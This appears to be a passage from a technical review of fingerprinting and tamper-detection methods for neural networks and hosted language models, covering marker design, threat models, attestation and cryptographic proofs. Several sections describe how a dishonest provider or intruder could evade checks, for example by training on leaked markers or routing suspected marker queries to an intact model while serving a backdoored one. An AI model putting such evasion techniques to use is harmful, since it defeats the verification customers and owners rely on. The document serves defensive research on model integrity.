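Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, point out that IPGuard and later methods chose this distance by rules of thumb. Their own method, AnaFP, calculates a range for it:

1. The owner picks a training image x that the model classifies with a wide margin.
2. An optimiser finds the smallest change δ that brings the image to the boundary.
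3. The owner multiplies the change by a stretch factor τ greater than 1, which carries the image past the boundary, and records the label that the model gives to x + τδ.

The lower limit on τ protects the label against the thief's changes. Suppose these changes can move any logit by at most ε. In the worst case the leading logit falls by ε and its rival rises by ε, so the label is safe if the margin exceeds 2ε. Near the boundary the margin grows roughly in proportion to the distance, at a rate c, the length of the margin's gradient. This gives

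τ > 1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖)

The upper limit keeps unrelated models from agreeing. Let m be the smallest margin by which such models favour the original class at x, and L the fastest rate at which their logits can change with the input. They all keep the original label if

τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

In the classifier with two weights, the point (0.10, 0.20) has g = −0.70 and lies 0.495 from the boundary. τ must exceed 1.14 if a thief can move each logit by 0.05, and must stay below 1.52 if unrelated models have m = 1.5 and L = 1. Yang and colleagues choose the value farthest from both limits, about 1.33 here, which puts the fingerprint at a margin of 0.23. A tampering marker at that margin would not detect any change this thief could make.

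The method cannot fully deliver the theorem's guarantee. The proof treats the margin as a linear function of distance, which is only approximately true. It also compares the fingerprint's new class only with the original one, so a third class could still score higher than both. Finally, the owner cannot know ε, m and L for every possible model and has to estimate them from a few examples. In the experiments, cautious estimates ruled out every candidate. Median values for the unrelated models left 56 fingerprints, and very loose values left 1,158, but the larger set worked less well.

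The tests used 120 stolen and modified models and 120 independent ones for each task. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.715 for IPGuard. AnaFP did much worse, at 0.756, when the thief used the stolen model only to train a new network on its outputs. The new network does not share the original model's weights, so there is no obvious limit on how far its logits may differ from the original's.

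The lower limit is also useful for detecting tampering. If numerical noise shifts each logit by at most ε, a marker whose top two logits differ by more than 2ε cannot change label from noise alone. An owner checking for tampering keeps this margin as little above 2ε as possible, while an owner fingerprinting a model adds room for any changes a thief might make to it.

### IrisFP and the biased tie

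In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) place ownership fingerprints near the point where all classes meet. They cite IBSF and SDBF as evidence that this region is highly specific to a model, but note that markers there are too fragile to identify a modified copy. They therefore bias the tie toward one randomly chosen class. In a classifier with C classes, the owner edits an image until that class has a probability of 1/C plus a fixed amount and the others share the rest equally.

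With ten classes and Geng and colleagues' bonus of 0.2, the chosen class gets 30% and each of the others 7.8%, a logit margin of 1.35. IBSF aims for a margin of zero. The equal split helps by keeping any single rival from getting close, whereas near an ordinary two-way boundary, a class with 30% might face a rival with 29%. But the robustness comes from the bonus, since the margin is zero at the point where all the classes meet. They found that a moderate bonus worked best, because smaller ones made the fingerprints too sensitive to changes in the model and larger ones made them less specific to it.

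The owner then makes several slightly different versions of each image, each biased towards a randomly chosen class, and treats the group as one fingerprint. The owner uses a set of stolen and independent reference models to find which groups best separate the two kinds and how many matches to require from each group. In the main tests, the owner sent 200 queries in 40 groups of five. Accuracy was highest when the owner called a model stolen if about 45% to 50% of the groups matched, so a stolen model can fail half the fingerprints and still be identified. A tampering check that tolerated so many changed labels would miss most attacks.

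On CIFAR-10, IrisFP reached an AUC of 0.893 for a ResNet-18 model, compared with 0.675 for IPGuard. The biased ties account for little of this improvement, since they reached only 0.691 when used alone. Selecting the best ones raised the AUC to 0.748, grouping them raised it to 0.812, and setting a separate threshold for each group added the rest. AnaFP reached 0.957 on the same dataset and type of network, but with a different set of test models. Two other methods tested in both experiments scored about 0.08 to 0.12 lower in the IrisFP tests, so AnaFP's higher score may not mean it is the better method.

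## What the checks assume about access and about the attacker

Most of the published detection rates come from tests in which the attacker altered the model but did not try to evade the check. A real attacker may know that someone is checking, have some of the markers, or run the server that answers the queries. Whether the rates still apply in those cases depends on what each method assumes about the attacker and about access to the model.

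### Access, storage and secrecy

| Method | Access needed to make markers | What the API must return | Who stores the markers | Must they stay secret? | Attacker's assumed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperNN | From the input format alone (GRID) to gradients (BADV) | Top label | The owner | Yes | Not the markers |
| Sensitive samples | Weights and gradients | Top label, though more output helps | Whoever makes them | Yes | The method but not the markers |
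| PublicCheck | Queries to a licensed copy, some training images | Top label | An independent server | Until first use | The deployed model's weights and many old markers |
| IBSF | Weights and gradients | Top label | A trusted third party | Mostly, but some may leak | The method and some markers |
| B3IT | Queries to the live service | First token, at low temperature | The customer | Not discussed | No attacker who tries to evade the check |

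SDBF also needs the weights to make its markers. RESF divides the work the same way IBSF does, but its verifier reads randomly sampled tokens instead of a fixed label.

Le Merrer and Trédan assume that the attacker never learns the markers. If the attacker is a dishonest provider, this can be strictly true only until the first check, when the verifier sends it the markers. The provider still does not learn which of the queries it receives are markers. Keeping the recorded labels secret adds no protection, because anyone with the original weights can compute them.

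### When an assumption about access fails

An owner without the weights can't use the gradient-based methods, but can still use GRID or PublicCheck. Limited output is harder to work around. Suppose a door lock uses a classifier that recognises ten people, five of whom may enter, and its interface reports only whether the door opens. On an input where all ten names tie, tampering changes the recognised name about 90% of the time. The door's response changes only if the new name belongs to the other group of five, which happens half the time, so a ten-way tie detects tampering no better than a two-way tie.

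A provider can also start returning less than before. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how language model providers could hide the use of a cheaper model. It notes that several large services removed or restricted an option for favouring particular tokens after researchers used it to reconstruct the model's logits. A dishonest provider could similarly withhold output to block a check. This is difficult when the check needs only the top label, because a classifier that returns no label is of little use.

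The record-and-compare procedure also assumes that an intact model always gives a marker the same label, but numerical noise can change the label when the margin is very narrow.

Stored markers need protection against changes as well as leaks. If an intruder can overwrite the recorded labels with those of the altered model, the check will pass. A hash of the marker set, stored separately, would reveal the change.

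### An attacker who does not know about the check

The weakest attacker tries to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs and has no reason to think about markers. This could be an intruder who plants a backdoor in a stored file, or a provider who compresses a model to save money. The published flip rates apply to such attackers as long as the alteration is about as large as those tested.

Even this attacker gets some protection by accident, because a change small enough to preserve accuracy usually flips fewer markers too.

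B3IT also gives less assurance against an attacker who knows the border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues proved that an exact tie reveals almost any small change to the weights. This should catch a provider who changes the model for unrelated reasons, but an attacker who knows the inputs can look for one of the exceptions.

### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who knows the method and has the original weights can make markers of the same kind as the owner's, though not the same ones. The attacker can then use them to train the altered model to keep the original labels near the boundary.

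In tests by He and colleagues, the extra training made tampering easier to detect with sensitive samples. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained an altered model on 1,000 sensitive samples per class, together with the unedited source images. More than 80% of sensitive samples then failed to reveal the tampering. If each sample independently had a 20% chance of revealing it, ten samples would still detect it 89% of the time, compared with more than 99.95% for fewer than ten samples in He and colleagues' original tests.

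The difference may come from the amount of training data or the kind of tampering, since Wang and colleagues used a compressed model and He and colleagues used poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues were also testing a method that competes with their own. Whatever the reason, an owner can't rely on the earlier finding that this attack backfires.

### An attacker who holds some markers

Bai and colleagues assume that attackers will obtain some IBSF markers, either by making them or by collecting them from accomplices. To test this, they made 1,000 additional markers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and gave them to the simulated attacker. The attacker tampered with the model while training it to keep the original labels on all 1,000. They ran the test with two kinds of tampering, a backdoor and the attack that mislabels one random training image and fine-tunes every layer.

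As training continued, detection with the known markers fell to zero, while detection with 1,000 fresh markers fell by only about 10%. Bai and colleagues ran the experiment at K = 2 and K = 6, using one marker per check.

They attribute the difference to the variety of source images. Markers made from different photographs lie near different parts of the boundary, so training the model to give the right label for one marker has little effect on the others.

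The reported conclusion that adaptive attackers are ineffective against IBSF holds only if the verifier has fresh markers. An owner who keeps using a leaked set will detect nothing. The effect of a partial leak depends on how many of the markers the attacker knows. Suppose fresh markers flip 70% of the time, so four are enough for 99% confidence. If the attacker knows half of the owner's pool, and the owner draws from it at random, the average flip rate falls to 35% and the check needs 11 markers.

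The experiment also does not show how detection changes as the attacker gets more markers. At 0.17 seconds per marker, the speed Bai and colleagues report for this kind of network, an attacker with the weights could make 1,000 markers in about three minutes and 100,000 in under five hours. Training on that many might reduce detection with fresh markers by much more than 10%, or force the altered model to copy the original's boundary so closely that the tampering no longer works. Nobody has reported such a test for IBSF.

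Wang and colleagues gave their simulated attacker between 10 and 2,000 PublicCheck markers per class, along with 20% of the original training data. After the attacker trained the altered model on them, it gave the original labels to fewer than 2% of the markers in the check. In a second test, the attacker had stolen the data used to build PublicCheck's autoencoder, trained a similar one, and produced 2,000 imitation markers. After training on these, the altered model gave the original labels to fewer than 1% of the real markers.

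Bai and colleagues' explanation is that each marker constrains only a small part of the boundary. This fits both sets of results better than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that a network treats randomly scattered markers as noise and does not learn from them. Their suggestion can't be the general explanation, since the network in the IBSF experiment learned the right label for every leaked marker.

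### A provider who controls every answer

A dishonest provider can choose which queries reach the altered model, while an intruder who alters a stored file and leaves cannot. The provider can keep the original model, use it to answer any query that looks like a marker, and send everything else to the altered one. Bai and colleagues list such a provider as a threat, but they tested only retraining.

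PublicCheck's other three tests asked whether a provider could recognise the markers:

- Wang and colleagues compared markers with ordinary images by the model's confidence, by similarity to natural images, and by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce them. The autoencoder test recognised more than 91.2% of markers made by changing individual pixels, but fewer than 2.3% of PublicCheck's.
- They trained a classifier on leaked markers to separate markers from ordinary images. It was right half the time, which is no better than guessing.
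- They trained two generative models on stolen data, each with a component that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. One scored 50%. The other scored about 49.5%, which Wang and colleagues call slightly better than guessing, so the figure may be an error rate.

They conclude that a provider cannot identify the markers and would have to stop manipulating its answers. But they mention a stricter setting of the autoencoder test that recognised 90% of PublicCheck's markers while wrongly flagging about half of ordinary images. A provider might accept that many false positives. If only one marker in ten reached the altered model, and each of those flipped 59% of the time, five markers would detect the tampering only about 26% of the time.

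How much a provider loses by wrongly flagging so many queries depends on its motive. A provider who compresses a model to save money would have to run the full model for half its ordinary traffic, and so would lose half the saving. Someone who has planted a backdoor would lose almost nothing, because the original model can answer every query that doesn't contain the trigger. Markers don't contain the trigger, so none of the methods would detect a backdoor served this way.

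Later work also weakens the claim that providers can't recognise the markers. Hoque and colleagues found that a provider can identify about 98% of PublicCheck markers, so the failure of a few detectors does not rule out a better one. Wang and colleagues report that the model's confidence and logits were similar for markers and ordinary images. This is surprising, because a marker near the boundary should have an unusually narrow margin, which the provider can see.

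None of the published tests described here combined recognition with retraining. Wang and colleagues excluded two threats from their study: customers who overload the server with requests for markers, and attacks on the exchange of encryption keys. They also assume that the verification server is honest.

For language models, Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no general software method could reliably expose a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise describes audits based only on a model's output as having limited robustness against realistic forms of substitution.

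### Why markers should look natural and be used once

A verifier facing a dishonest provider needs markers that look natural and are used only once, as in PublicCheck. The provider will eventually notice an ordinary-looking photograph that is sent repeatedly, and it may notice an image of random static, such as a GRID marker, the first time.

B3IT does not disguise its checks. Its prompts are often a single token, and every check repeats each prompt three times. It therefore suits a provider who isn't looking for checks, the case Chauvin and colleagues study. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* was designed for providers who might react to an audit. It uses natural-looking prompts and sends each one only once.

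### What a passed check covers

Large services run many copies of a model, and a check reaches only the copies that happen to answer its queries. If a share q of requests goes to an altered copy and each marker there flips with probability p, a check with s markers detects the alteration with probability

1 − (1 − qp)ˢ

At p = 0.9, two markers give 99% confidence when every request goes to the altered model. When only 20% of requests go to it, the verifier needs 24 markers for the same confidence.

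This happens without any dishonesty. The infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected at most 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had an independent 16% chance of being affected, a check with five queries would have missed the problem 42% of the time. A B3IT check, which uses 15 requests, would have missed it 7% of the time, and on average only two or three of its requests would have been affected.

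A provider can also deliberately answer some queries with a different model. Cai and colleagues tested Model Equality Testing, the method that compares longer texts, on a mixture in which 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy. It flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an intact model.

A pass also covers only the time of the check. A provider can change the model an hour later, or serve an altered model between two daily checks. B3IT's live experiment counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have missed a substitution that lasted only a weekend. Checking at random times makes the schedule harder to predict. Customers who send markers from their ordinary accounts at least test the service they receive.

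### Tampering and authorised updates

A changed label shows that the model's behaviour has changed, but not who changed it or why. Retraining on better data can move the boundary in the same way as retraining to install a backdoor. Chauvin and colleagues aim to detect changes whatever their origin. The only change they could confirm from a provider's own records was a replacement that Together AI had announced publicly.

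Definitions of tampering also differ. Le Merrer and Trédan count any change to the weights as an attack unless the model's creator or operator made it. An operator who quietly compresses a customer's model is not an attacker under that definition, but the compression would count as tampering if only the owner could authorise changes.

The verifier needs outside information to tell an update from tampering. An owner who releases a new version can make new markers for it and publish their labels along with the release date. If the old markers change labels but the new ones match their published labels, the announced update probably explains the change. If neither set matches, something else has changed. During a gradual rollout, some servers will match the old record and others the new one, so the verifier also needs to know when the rollout should end.

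A provider's announcement is weaker evidence than the owner's record. A dishonest provider could describe a compressed model as a routine update, and a customer with only the old labels could not test that claim.

### Who recorded the original labels

The check compares the deployed model with a record that someone must have made from the right model. In TamperNN and IBSF, the owner or someone the owner appoints makes the record, and in PublicCheck the agent who holds the licensed copy does. Customers can use these records to detect a change made before their first query, but they have to trust whoever made them. In B3IT, customers make their own record, so they don't have to trust anyone else's, but they can detect only changes made after they record it.

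An owner in a dispute with a cloud provider could also lie about the record, claiming that the original model gave a marker a label it never gave. To guard against this, the owner could give the provider a hash of the marker set along with the model and reveal the markers only if a dispute arises. Both sides could then run them on the delivered file. The papers on these methods do not test this arrangement, and it would work only if both sides agreed on which file the owner had delivered.

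### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation tries to establish directly which software is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The hardware hashes the program's initial code and configuration, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the report also includes a fresh challenge from the customer, so the provider can't reuse an old report.

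If the signed hash covers the weights, attestation can reveal changes too small to change the classifier's output on any marker. The customer still needs a correct hash for comparison and must know that the attested machine is the one answering the queries.

The slowdown from this protection is modest. Cai and colleagues measured an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an NVIDIA H100 processor. The protected version produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second when handling 64 requests at once, and 15.4% fewer when handling one. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

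*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its high-speed memory or the direct links between processors, while its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

Physical access is a more basic problem. *πCreds* (2026) reports that attackers can extract the signing key by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory, which makes attestation worthless. Chip makers don't promise to prevent physical attacks, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers gave up this protection to keep the overhead low. A dishonest provider with its own data centre has this physical access. Attestation is more convincing when the provider rents machines from a cloud company that the customer trusts.

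The provider has to cooperate throughout. According to Cai and colleagues, it needs suitable hardware, an attestation service, a way for customers to verify the hashes of the weights, and serving software with open-source components. A provider with something to hide can refuse to offer any of these.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions instead of trust in a chip maker, and that anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

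The customer still has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the verifier compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. The party that announces this identity has the same role as the person who records the markers' labels. If someone planted a backdoor before the commitment was made, every proof will still be valid.

The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert models to integers or fixed-point numbers. The committed model is therefore a quantized version, which is harder to compare with the original because the two may label inputs near the decision boundary differently.

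Most of the overhead comes from producing the proofs. Xia and colleagues cite close to 15 minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, assuming that each new token needs a separate proof and that each proof takes about as long. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once. One of them handles 86 to 174 tokens per minute, but only for models with 124 to 270 million weights. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model, which comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

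Weaker guarantees can take much less time to provide. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all intermediate values of a computation and later reveals only some of them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it relies on what the paper calls separability assumptions instead of purely cryptographic ones.

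All these systems require the provider to run extra software and generate the proofs. A customer can't force an unwilling provider to do this, but can send markers through the ordinary API without the provider's permission.
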